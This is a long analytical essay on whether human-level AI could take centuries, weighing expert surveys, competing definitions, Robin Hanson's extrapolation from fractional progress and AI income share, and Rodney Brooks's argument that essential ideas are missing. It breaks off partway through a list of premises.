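# Could human-level AI take centuries? The arguments over very long timelines and the evidence long-range predictions need

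## What the claim says, and what counts as human-level AI

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly any intellectual task a capable human can. Researchers' published guesses about when it will arrive differ by more than a century. Between February and August 2018, the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 well-known researchers and entrepreneurs for his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). He asked each for the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing. Eighteen named a year, most anonymously. Of the two who answered on the record, Ray Kurzweil, a futurist then at Google, said 2029, and Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded iRobot, said 2200. In *When Will Science Achieve AI*, Ford put the average guess at 2099, although some participants expected human-level AI within 20 years.

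Ford called the survey very informal, and the average deserves little weight. He picked the participants himself, seven of the 23 had past or present ties to Google or its parent company, and a few very distant dates can greatly shift a mean of 18 numbers. The spread of answers is a more solid finding. In Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), Ford described AI as "an unsettled field" and "not like physics". IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner* (2017) had collected a similar range of answers. Kurzweil gave 2029 there too, the psychologist Gary Marcus thought fluent reading and reasoning possible in 20 to 50 years, and the economist Robin Hanson expected human-level AI to take two to four centuries unless engineers first emulate human brains in software.

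### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that human-level AI could take centuries may mean any of three things. The weakest is that centuries are possible, so a sensible forecast gives some real probability to dates that far off. A stronger claim is that centuries are the best guess. The strongest is that human-level AI is so unlikely to arrive within the next few decades that nobody needs to plan for it. People easily confuse these claims, partly because the same sentence can express all three.

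An invented forecast helps to distinguish them. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2030, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2045 and a 90% chance that it arrives by 2150. The remaining 10% covers later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. This probability distribution over arrival dates is usually called her timeline. Her median is 2045, the date by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not. Her 80% interval runs from her 10% date, 2030, to her 90% date, 2150, so she gives a 20% chance that human-level AI arrives outside that range or never. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), treats an 80% interval as a decent statement of the dates a person finds credible. Her tail is the probability she leaves for dates far beyond the median, here the 10% after 2150.

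The forecast is lopsided, with the early end of its interval 15 years before the median and the late end 105 years after it. Most timelines have roughly this shape, because human-level AI cannot arrive earlier than the present and there is no fixed date by which it must arrive.

This forecaster agrees that human-level AI could take more than a century, since she gives that outcome about one chance in ten. But her median is 19 years away, meaning she puts half her probability on it arriving by then, so she rejects the claims that centuries are the best guess and that the next few decades can be ruled out. If she tells a journalist that it might take centuries, that is true, but a headline saying that an expert expects it to take centuries would misreport her.

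Someone with a very long timeline, meaning a median a century or more ahead, does not have to dismiss the chance that human-level AI arrives soon. Suppose they think the arrival rate, which is the chance per year that human-level AI arrives given that it has not arrived yet, is the same every year. If the rate is *r*, the chance of arrival within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. A rate of about 0.35% a year gives a median roughly two centuries away and a 10% chance of arrival within 30 years. To keep the same median and push that 10% below 1%, they have to believe that the rate is close to zero now and will climb later. They need a reason to believe this, such as knowing that a necessary discovery has not yet been made.

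The implication also fails in the other direction, because someone can rule out human-level AI in the next few decades without accepting that it could take centuries. For example, a person could be sure that it won't exist before 2080 and equally sure that it will exist by 2110.

Brooks holds all three claims, though no single quotation shows it. Ford asked for a 50% date, so Brooks's answer of 2200 is a median and doesn't show how likely he thinks human-level AI is in the early years. But when Axios compared his view with Kurzweil's date of 2029, Brooks called that date "Nonsense" and said machines by then would be only as smart as a mouse. He went further in his reply to IEEE Spectrum, saying "Not in our lifetimes" and predicting a wait of "well over 100 years". He bases his view on how much of the problem he thinks remains unsolved.

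AI researchers' combined forecast is closer to the invented forecaster's. AI Impacts, a research group that keeps a record of surveys of AI researchers, lists the combined answers of 1,714 researchers in 2023 as a 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 and 90% by 2186. The forecast therefore leaves a tenth of its probability for dates more than 160 years after the survey, although its median is less than 25 years after it. Only about 15% of the researchers approached took part, and the combined forecast may not match any individual's view. The 90% date is also much less stable than the median. In the 2022 survey, the corresponding years were 2029, 2060 and 2288, so in a single year the median moved by 13 years and the 90% date by about a century. Both forecasts have a long tail, but the exact 90% date carries very little information.

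### What exactly has to arrive

All of these dates depend on what respondents take "human-level AI" to mean. The phrase doesn't specify which human, which tasks or what cost. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, sees that vagueness as an advantage. In a 2025 essay on long timelines in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, she prefers "human-level AI" to "AGI" because the vaguer phrase prompts people to ask "human-level at what?", whereas experts mean such different things by "AGI" that the term causes confusion. Survey respondents, however, need a more definite description of what they are being asked to date.

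In their 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Ord quotes as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This target is demanding because it covers every task, so one exception is enough to delay the date, and because it sets a condition on cost. A machine that matched a good lawyer or engineer at ten times the salary would be human-level in the ordinary sense but would not count as HLMI.

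Even HLMI has a second definition that is easier to meet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the forecasting literature for the American research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human researchers checked it. The review describes HLMI in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another, following an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, as systems that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The second definition is easier to meet because it leaves out some jobs and requires only typical human performance. Anyone comparing HLMI dates from different surveys has to check which definition the respondents saw.

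In the survey, full automation of labour means the point when every occupation could be fully automated. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2116 for it, against 2047 for HLMI, although on the face of it the two should arrive at about the same time, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to economic deployment, but the question was about what machines could do, not whether they would be deployed. Whatever the explanation, a change of wording moved the median by 69 years, which bears on how far anyone should trust such answers.

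AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is the loosest of the terms. It serves as a near-synonym of human-level AI, and Sarma and colleagues collect a whole family of definitions for it and its neighbours:

- OpenAI's charter speaks of systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, without settling which work counts or how much "most" is.
- Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who build forecasting models, use a stricter target: a system at least as good as the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.
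- Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, among them reasoning, memory and perception, and compute a score. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, got 57%, with serious deficits in long-term memory.

Forecasts can also appear to conflict because they date different events. Sarma and colleagues separate the first appearance of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its spread into ordinary products and from its measurable effects on work, security and the economy. Computer scientists usually forecast the first appearance and economists the measurable effects, so a computer scientist's forecast of 2030 and an economist's forecast of 2045 can both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after the first factories adopted electric power. The same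 lag may not recur with AI, because software spreads faster than electric motors did. A lag that long could explain a disagreement of decades, but not the much larger gap between 2029 and 2200.

Forecasters sometimes openly change the question they are answering. IEEE Spectrum asked when computers would be as capable as the brain, but Brooks rewrote the question and gave a date for machines "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans". None of the definitions above includes consciousness, and a machine could do every job in the economy without anyone knowing whether it was conscious. His "well over 100 years" in that interview is therefore not a forecast of HLMI and isn't directly comparable to the survey median of 2047. His answer to Ford is the better one to use, because Ford asked simply about human-level AI.

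### A threshold without an edge

Even if everyone settled on one definition, there might be no particular year in which AI first met it. Ord compares the situation to hikers climbing a mountain that rises into the clouds. From the valley, it makes sense to talk about being inside the cloud and to pack ropes for the poor visibility there. On the way up, the haze thickens so gradually that the hikers cannot say at any step that they have just entered the cloud, though once above it they all agree that they passed through. Ord argues that a concept with a blurred boundary is still useful, most of all from a distance and least close up. He places AGI and human-level intelligence in the cloud, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, above it.

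Ord thinks AI is already entering the blurry boundary of what counts as AGI, and some scholars say it is already AGI. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a Comment in *Nature* that current large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, qualify. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they start by removing requirements that no individual human meets. They argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, superintelligence or a brain like ours. It does not require a body either, since the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They then weigh the evidence in three tiers. The lowest covers basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next covers gold-medal performance in olympiads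 and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest covers revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that the leading models have passed the lower two tiers, and that few humans reach the top one.

If they are right, the claim that AGI could take centuries is already false. But they compare a model's breadth of competence with an individual person's, whereas HLMI requires machines to outperform the whole human workforce at every task, and at lower cost. A model could pass the test in the *Nature* piece and remain decades or longer from HLMI. Even the individual comparison has no agreed result, since Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a low score on a measure also based on a single educated adult. Ord would set the bar a bit higher than the four do, though he grants that the matter is open to debate. Anyone who now forecasts centuries has to name something that systems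 of 2026 cannot do, because "human-level" alone no longer identifies it.

### How "long" timelines became short

The meaning of "long" has also changed. Toner recalls in her essay that suggesting human-level AI at any time in the first half of this century once required a bold argument and strong evidence. A 2016 post used 8,500 words to defend the claim that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%. Before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant that advanced AI might come in 10 or 20 years, while people with "long" timelines saw no evidence of it coming in, say, the next 30. Ord, retelling Toner's argument, extends the old sceptical position to doubt that it would come this century at all. He adds that many firm believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. His example of a long timeline today comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch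 AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

Toner's version of the old view differs from Ord's. In hers, sceptics saw no evidence that human-level AI would arrive within 30 years, which did not commit them to a median date in the 2100s. It would therefore be a mistake to think that many people once forecast centuries and have since recanted. Self-described sceptics now accept earlier dates than they once did.

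A commenter on the essay objected that long timelines have become short only among the people Toner knows in tech circles. The commenter wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The anecdote covers only one profession's view of its own work, and the commenter allowed that the physicists may not have known the latest systems, while adding that technologists may not know physics. The commenter is right to be wary about whose opinions get counted. The 2023 survey reached beyond the AI companies to people who had recently published AI research, including academics, and its median of 2047 makes a very long timeline a minority view there too. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that some of those researchers still gave dates hundreds of years away.

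## Robin Hanson's case: extrapolating from past progress

Robin Hanson, an economist, told IEEE Spectrum to expect a wait of two to four centuries, an estimate he bases on a simple calculation. He worked as an AI researcher at Lockheed and then NASA from 1985 to 1993. In August 2012 he attended UAI, a conference for specialists in probability and AI, and tried to judge how far the field had come in about twenty years. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that it had covered 5–10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability. A few colleagues there who had spent as long in the field roughly agreed and had not noticed progress speeding up.

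A field that covers 5% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years would need 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years to cover all of it at the same rate. A field that covers 10% would need 200 years. Subtracting the 20 years already gone leaves 380 or 180. Hanson suspected that 5–10% was typical of AI as a whole. If so, human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates of progress, and perhaps many centuries.

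A field's fractional progress is the share of the distance to human-level ability that it covers in a given period. Researchers estimate it from years they have lived through, so they don't have to predict anything. The only prediction is the assumption that each of the next 20-year periods will bring as much progress as the last one.

### Fifteen veterans and a larger survey

Between 2012 and 2017 Hanson asked other researchers he met at workshops, talks and private events the same question. He wanted people with about 20 years in a subfield, and he asked them to judge it as people had conceived of it 20 years earlier. He did this to avoid bias, since one can always look back and define an area in which AI has made great progress.

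| Year | Who answered | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few UAI attendees | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer |
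| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level at the start | No answer |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
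| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level at the start | No answer |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations humans can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer |

Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, gave no percentage. He agreed with Cardie and Faltings, and said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years.

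Hanson asked about fifteen people in all, as he happened to meet them. Their answers differ so widely that the result depends heavily on how they are combined. At a steady pace, Husfeldt's answer implies a wait of more than 4,000 years and Faltings's implies no wait at all. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) used the median, assuming that human-level AI arrives when the middle subfield reaches human level, and got a wait of 372 years from 2020, or until 2392. Mitchell's answer alone gives the same figure, because it implies 400 years in total, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another eight by 2020.

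AI Impacts did the same arithmetic on a larger sample. Its 2016 survey had asked machine learning researchers how long they had worked in their subfield and how much of the distance to human level the subfield had covered in that time. The 107 usable answers implied a median wait of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's data. That points to 2056, the same year respondents gave when asked directly about HLMI. The implied wait was 32 years for people who described machine learning as a whole and 44 years for those who described a narrower subfield.

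At Hanson's suggestion, AI Impacts also sorted the answers by experience, which explains part of the gap.

| Time in subfield | Respondents | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years (included in the row above) | 8 | 142 years |

This pattern could mean that most of the progress came recently, so newcomers have seen only the fast years while veterans average them with slow ones. In that case the newcomers' answers describe the current pace better. But newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen, in which case the veterans' answers deserve more trust. A sample of eight people is too small to show which explanation is right. The 2016 survey also reached only machine learning researchers, whereas Hanson's respondents included people from areas such as knowledge representation. If human-level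 AI requires progress in those areas too, 36 years may be too short.

Researchers asked for a date often say 40 or 50 years, but Hanson prefers to use their estimates of percentage progress. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that people thinking about a distant, abstract event rely on simple theories and neglect messy details, while someone who has worked on the same problems for 20 years remembers every obstacle that remains. He also pointed out that the dates change with the wording of the question, as they do between HLMI and the full automation of labour. These are fair criticisms of asking for dates, but a percentage depends on both the progress made and the progress still needed, and long experience gives a researcher good knowledge only of the progress made.

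### How much depends on a steady pace

Nine of Hanson's respondents commented on the pace of progress. Four said progress was accelerating, three saw no change and two said it was slowing. (The summary of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* mentions only one report of acceleration, but the table below it lists four.) In the 2016 survey, 67% said progress in their subfield was accelerating.

Acceleration shortens the wait more than one might expect. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance to human level in its first 20 years, and each later 20-year period brings *g* times the gain of the one before. After *n* periods the total is 0.05 × (*g*^*n* − 1) / (*g* − 1), and the field reaches human level when this equals 1. If the gain doubles each time, the first four periods bring 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and the field reaches human level partway through the fifth, after about 88 years.

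| Gain in each 20-year period, compared with the one before | Time to cover the whole distance |
|---|---|
| 10% smaller | Never, because progress levels off halfway |
| The same | 400 years |
| 20% larger | About 177 years |
| 50% larger | About 118 years |
| Twice as large | About 88 years |

For a field that started in 1992, a steady pace leads to 2392 and doubling leads to about 2080.

Hanson's respondents may not have been able to tell these paths apart. If the gains double every 20 years, a field that covers 5% of the distance to human-level ability in its first 20 years covers about 2.1 points in the first decade and 2.9 in the second. Nobody can measure that distance to within a percentage point. A researcher on the 88-year path could therefore easily report 5% progress and no noticeable acceleration, just as a researcher on the 400-year path would. The same imprecision could hide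 a slowdown, and a field whose pace falls by a tenth every 20 years would never reach human-level ability. So even if every answer in the survey is sincere and roughly accurate, the answers are compatible with human-level AI this century, in several centuries or not at all.

Three of the four people who saw acceleration said when it began, and all three put the start within the five years before they answered, in 2015 or 2016. Kautz's answer for language was 10% of the distance in 20 years, which implies another 5% between 2016 and 2026 if the pace holds. Chen and colleagues say that language models now solve doctoral-level problems in several fields. Even someone who doubts that these models are AGI would struggle to describe the change in language technology since 2016 as 5% of the distance. This is a rough check that covers only language, and the answers for robotics were lower.

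### The computing power behind each five per cent

The computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold in the 20 years before Hanson first asked his question. So if a field had covered 5% of the distance, as a researcher might estimate, it had done so with the help of that growth. Extending the same pace into the future assumes that the growth continues. Since 372 years contain 18.6 periods of 20 years, the extrapolation implies that computing power would grow by a factor of 1,000^18.6, or about 10^56, by the time human-level AI arrived.

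Treating prices and budgets separately gives a similar number. If the price of computation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, a dollar will buy about 10^48 times as much after 372 years. If the world economy keeps growing at 3.5% a year, the largest AI project can also spend at least 10^5 times as much, so it could buy about 10^53 times as much computation. OpenAI needed about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, so the largest training run of 2392 would use about 10^76.

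That far exceeds any plausible estimate of the computation that went into human evolution. It also exceeds what all the sunlight that ever reached the Earth could have powered, given the minimum energy that physics requires for each step of ordinary computing. Since evolution produced human intelligence, critics of the extrapolation conclude that researchers should need far fewer than 10^76 operations, and so should reach human-level AI long before 2392 if computing keeps growing as it has. They argue that the percentages mislead because later increases in computing cover more of the distance to human level than earlier increases of the same size. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolutionary time and more than 90% of the growth in brain size, yet few people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as 90% of the way to human level.

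The objection gets weaker as the estimate gets shorter. A 142-year wait implies about 10^21-fold growth, which is still enormous but easier to defend, and a 36-year wait implies about 250,000-fold growth.

A defender of the long estimate can say that computing power was never the bottleneck. If AI lacks ideas that only decades of research can supply, the 10^56 is a by-product of the wait and doesn't measure what human-level AI requires. This reply is reasonable but awkward for Hanson, who has suggested that researchers find better algorithms largely because better hardware lets them test more candidates. He has also counted the wait in doublings of the world economy, about twenty in three centuries, which suggests he thinks progress comes from growing resources.

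A defender could also reply that computing power will stop growing long before it reaches 10^56 times its present level. Progress would then slow, and the wait would exceed 372 years. To rule this out, critics need to use the comparison with evolution to show that human-level AI is within reach before the growth stops. A defender can doubt that comparison too, because creatures that ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve can only live where it did evolve, however unlikely that was.

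Hanson's own condition for extrapolating from the past raises a worse problem for the 372-year figure. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that past experience is a guide only while the field stays in a similar regime, with similar problems, tools, people and incentives. For several years after 2012, the computing used for the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold increase took three years instead of the 20 it had taken before. The period from 1992 to 2012 was therefore a poor guide to the decade that followed.

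### Old demonstrations and small steps

Hanson has other reasons for expecting a long wait. In 1983, as a physics student, he read about dramatic new demonstrations of AI, decided that human-level AI must be close, and left for Silicon Valley to work on it. He writes in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that he was "quite wrong" and that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. In the 2019 interview, he listed earlier booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s. He granted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, was a large step, but thought computing had seen steps at least as large before.

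This history is a good reason to distrust one's own amazement. It is much less useful for predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because a boom that did end in human-level AI would also begin with impressive demonstrations. Hanson concludes from his mistake that people are "quite bad at judging distances in this terrain", but that also applies to a veteran's estimate that a field has come 5% of the way.

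His more substantial argument is about what he calls lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. Hanson thinks that innovation mostly comes in small steps. In every academic field, he says, the most cited papers receive only a small fraction of all citations. The best locomotives improved mostly in small steps from about 1800 onwards. He expects intelligence to work the same way, as a large collection of tools that are each useful for only some things. Open Philanthropy (2016) recorded his summary of the opposite view, that the brain relies on a fairly small number of algorithms or structural features, so a single insight could improve AI greatly and make the next insight easier to find.

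Lumpiness affects how likely an early arrival is. Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If human-level AI depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving is about half a percent every year, including next year. If it depends on thousands of small improvements, fast and slow progress on them averages out, and Hanson says the wait will be perhaps 10% shorter or longer than expected. The argument therefore mainly supports ruling out an early arrival, and does not show that the average wait is 200 years.

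Smooth progress doesn't rule out an early date, because researchers who were ten years from human-level AI could also get there in small steps. To rule one out, Hanson has to know that the field is still far away, and for this he returns to the judgement of experienced researchers. His account of human evolution somewhat complicates his case too. He believes that human brains have nearly the same architecture as chimpanzee brains, and that modest improvements took our ancestors past a threshold at which they could accumulate culture. This counts against a single secret of intelligence, but it is also a case in which small changes had enormous effects within a short time.

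### How much of the world's income goes to AI

Hanson also writes that people pay far more for human workers than for machines, far more for machines than for computers, and far more for computers than for AI. He would start to worry about AI displacing people once AI's share of this spending became high, but it had "long been very low" and was rising very slowly. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast interview with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the company Mechanize, one of the guests notes that anyone who extends this trend, as Hanson likes to do, will conclude that full automation is centuries away.

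This test has the advantage that nobody has to estimate the distance to human level, and it can be repeated with figures from 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put the annualised revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, above $65 billion at the end of July. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, reported nearly $70 billion for OpenAI in late September. Both numbers are unaudited, come from unnamed sources, and scale recent revenue up to a full year. Together they make about $135 billion.

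World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking puts labour's share of output at two-thirds, which would make world labour income about $80 trillion. The two companies' revenue equals about 0.17% of that. Other companies also sell AI, but even three times as much revenue would be only half a percent of labour income, so the level is still very low, as Hanson said.

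The growth no longer fits his description. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). If the Axios figure is right, it more than tripled again in the first nine months of 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* put Anthropic's growth earlier in the year at an annualised 8,400%, or 85-fold.

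For $135 billion to equal today's world labour income it would have to grow about 590-fold. How long that takes depends entirely on how one extends the trend:

| Assumed growth in AI revenue | Time to reach $80 trillion a year |
|---|---|
| $100 billion more each year | About 800 years |
| 20% a year | About 35 years |
| Doubling every year | About 9 years |
| Tripling every year | Under 6 years |

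None of these is a forecast, and no company can multiply its revenue 85-fold a year for long. But the same small share could mean a wait of centuries or of a few years, depending on whether the forecaster assumes it grows by a constant amount or at a constant rate. The percentages Hanson used to measure progress toward human level had the same weakness. An income share of 0.17% suggests a long wait only if the share is growing slowly, and in 2026 it is growing quickly.

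People also disagree about whether revenue is evidence of progress towards human-level AI. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that cautious forecasters should give real weight to revenue trends. Yarrow Bouchard commented that the growth also fits an investment bubble, or narrow uses of AI that make money without leading to AGI soon. Bouchard is right that revenue does not show how general a system is, but anyone who accepted a flat income share as evidence that human-level AI was far off should accept a steep rise as at least some evidence that it is nearer.

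The test could also understate AI's progress, because customers may pay much less for work than it is worth. If competition pushes the price of AI down towards the cost of running it, AI could take over many tasks while its share of income stays small.

### The median of 2150, and what Hanson has said since

Hanson's best-known date comes from the same article as his income comparison. The editors asked six people by what year they saw a 50% chance that a machine would match or exceed most humans in every learning, reasoning or intellectual domain. Hanson answered roughly 2150. He said his uncertainty was wide, but he was "pretty sure" it would not happen within thirty years and would be happy to bet on it. The article is undated, but he names GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as the systems then in the news, which places it in the early 2020s, so his answer is not a reaction to the systems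 of 2026.

Hanson's median of 2150 is more than two centuries earlier than the 2392 that his survey implies, probably partly because the median covers whichever method reaches human-level AI first. His estimate of two to four centuries for conventional AI left out brain emulations, or ems, which are computer models of particular human brains detailed enough to think as those people do. Hanson has long been interested in ems, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) is about a society of them. In the article he says that emulation is a bit more likely than language models to reach human level first.

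Hanson's distant median estimate does not by itself justify his confidence that human-level AI won't arrive in the next thirty years. If the arrival rate were constant, a median about 128 years away would imply a 15% chance of arrival within the first thirty. His belief that progress is smooth gives him a reason to put the chance much lower, if he is also right that the field is still far from its goal.

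Bergal (2019), one of the AI Impacts interviewers, summarised Hanson's timeline as a century, perhaps multiple centuries. His statements from 2026 are harder to translate into a date. In *This time is always different* (2026), a post about proposals to pause AI development, Hanson describes AIs as humanity's descendants and treats AI as one more in a long series of big changes. A commenter took this to mean that he no longer thought AGI was decades or centuries away, but Hanson doesn't discuss in the post when it will arrive.

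Ten years after *The Age of Em* came out, he spoke a little more directly about timing in Info-Tech's podcast *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity*. He says he has come to fear, and perhaps even expect, that the em future "will be put off for longer" than he had hoped. The conversation also covers falling fertility, which could delay new technology by leaving fewer people to invent it. He still sees a substantial chance that ems will be the first human-level AI. A delay to ems would push back one of the two routes behind his median of 2150, and he does not say whether progress in language models has brought the other forward.

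## The argument that essential ideas are missing

Rodney Brooks doubts that current methods lead to human-level AI, however much researchers improve them. He thinks that someone still has to discover the principles it depends on, and that nobody can yet say what they are. He therefore thinks Hanson misses the main difficulty by asking how far AI has come and how fast it is moving.

His dates have moved later. He gave Ford the year 2200, but in a May 2019 blog post, *AGI Has Been Delayed*, he wrote that he wished he had said 2300, the date he was by then using in his talks. In 2025 he told the technology writer Om Malik, in the interview *iRobot Founder*, that AGI "could be 300 years away because we're dealing in the wrong kind of stuff". This is a weaker claim than his earlier dates, since he said only that 300 years is possible.

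### Alchemy, aircraft and the Moon

The "wrong kind of stuff" is computation. Brooks compares AI researchers with Isaac Newton, who by his account spent over half his life trying to turn lead into gold. Newton treated this as a chemistry problem because nobody knew of any other kind of process. But lead and gold differ in their atomic nuclei, so no skill in chemistry could have helped him. Brooks says that several fields born between 1945 and 1965, including AI and modern neuroscience, took computation as their main metaphor, and he asks whether computation is what happens in a brain. He adds that nobody can put a rocket into orbit by writing a program, however large.

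Whether the rocket comparison holds depends on what thinking produces. A simulated calculator gives correct sums because a sum is information, whereas a simulated rocket can't lift anything. Proofs, plans and diagnoses are also information, and they make up most of what people call intellectual work. Brooks's doubt applies better to robots, which have to handle real weights and forces.

Brooks had earlier compared AI research to the history of flight in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020). In this analogy, AI research from 1956 onwards got people off the ground in balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks, then gave them powered flight. Aircraft changed war, trade and travel, and Brooks expects today's AI to matter as much. But reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon, which a century of better aircraft would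 not achieve because it takes rockets, which work on different principles. Nobody knows how strong the gravity is in AI's case either, and on a planet with four times the Earth's diameter, chemical rockets might never be powerful enough to leave.

Brooks says he held the belief first and found the analogy afterwards, so the analogy explains his view without adding evidence for it. The history of flight also suggests an earlier date than his. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 and astronauts landed on the Moon 66 years later, in 1969. If deep learning's breakthrough in 2012 corresponds to the Wrights' flight, the Moon landing corresponds to 2078. The alchemy comparison gives a much longer wait, since Newton took up alchemy in the late 1660s and Ernest Rutherford discovered the nucleus more than 240 years later, in 1911. Neither history shows which of the two AI will resemble.

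Unlike the alchemists, who never made any gold, AI researchers have built many systems that do part of what a mind does. A commenter on the flight post argued similarly that, while the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, there are many useful and instructive stages between today's AI and a human mind. Brooks told Malik that if someone had described generative AI to him 15 years earlier, he would have said it could not work. He regards it as a way of encoding information, not as a step towards AGI.

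### Driving as a lower bound

In the 2019 post, Brooks also argued that human-level AI cannot arrive before cars that can drive themselves anywhere, because it must be able to drive as well as a person can. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to join the roads gradually over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded from this estimate that human-level AI would not arrive before about 2049 to 2069, and thought it would take much longer because driving is a small part of what people do.

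The logic is sound if human-level AI has to include driving, but the dates depend on how one reads Urmson. A commenter quoted other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by 30 to 50 years of spreading. On that reading, he was forecasting adoption, which is little evidence of when a machine will first be able to drive. Brooks replied that the early services would run only in limited areas and that unrestricted driving was still decades away. Even if Brooks is right about Urmson, the argument only rules out dates before the middle of this century and doesn't support a date as late as 2300.

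### Brooks's predictions and how they have done

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that an AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse would come no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He did not expect any robot before 2050 to have a real idea of its own existence, or of people's existence in the way a six-year-old understands it.

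In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that after eight years his predictions had held up "pretty well" but had been slightly too optimistic overall. For instance, he had expected conversational agents with long-term memory of context to be in use by 2025, and he says they still lack it. He also did not foresee how often SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would fly, or that large language models would be the next big thing in AI. He says Waymo's taxi service in San Francisco looked and felt like the one he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest, and that it arrived eight years before that date. He does not count this as a plain miss, because people still help the cars remotely.

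In mid-2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* left seven of his predictions about AI and robotics open, including all three about minds. He declared two others correct 18 months early because he saw no chance that robots would care for elderly people or carry parcels through front doors before 2028.

This is a respectable record, especially on robots and cars, where many company executives promised far more than they delivered. But most of these are "no earlier than" predictions, which can fail only if something arrives early. A forecaster who sets every date too late can therefore look accurate for many years. The predictions about minds have not yet been tested, and none of them extends past 2050, so even a perfect score would be little evidence about 2200 or 2300.

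An idea that seems to be missing may already exist, and it could take many years for anyone to see what it is good for. In 2018, Brooks predicted that the next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and said that someone was already working on it. Language models became that thing in 2023, and the paper behind them, *Attention Is All You Need*, had come out in June 2017, about six months before he wrote. He was right about the timing and right that the idea already existed, but after 42 years in the field, he did not know which idea it was. Similarly, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation that governs rockets in 1903, the year the Wrights first flew.

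### From missing ideas to a date

Without the analogies, the argument has three premises:

1. Human-level AI depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.
2. More data, more computing power and further refinement of current methods will not supply them.
3. Nobody knows how many discoveries are needed or how long each will take.

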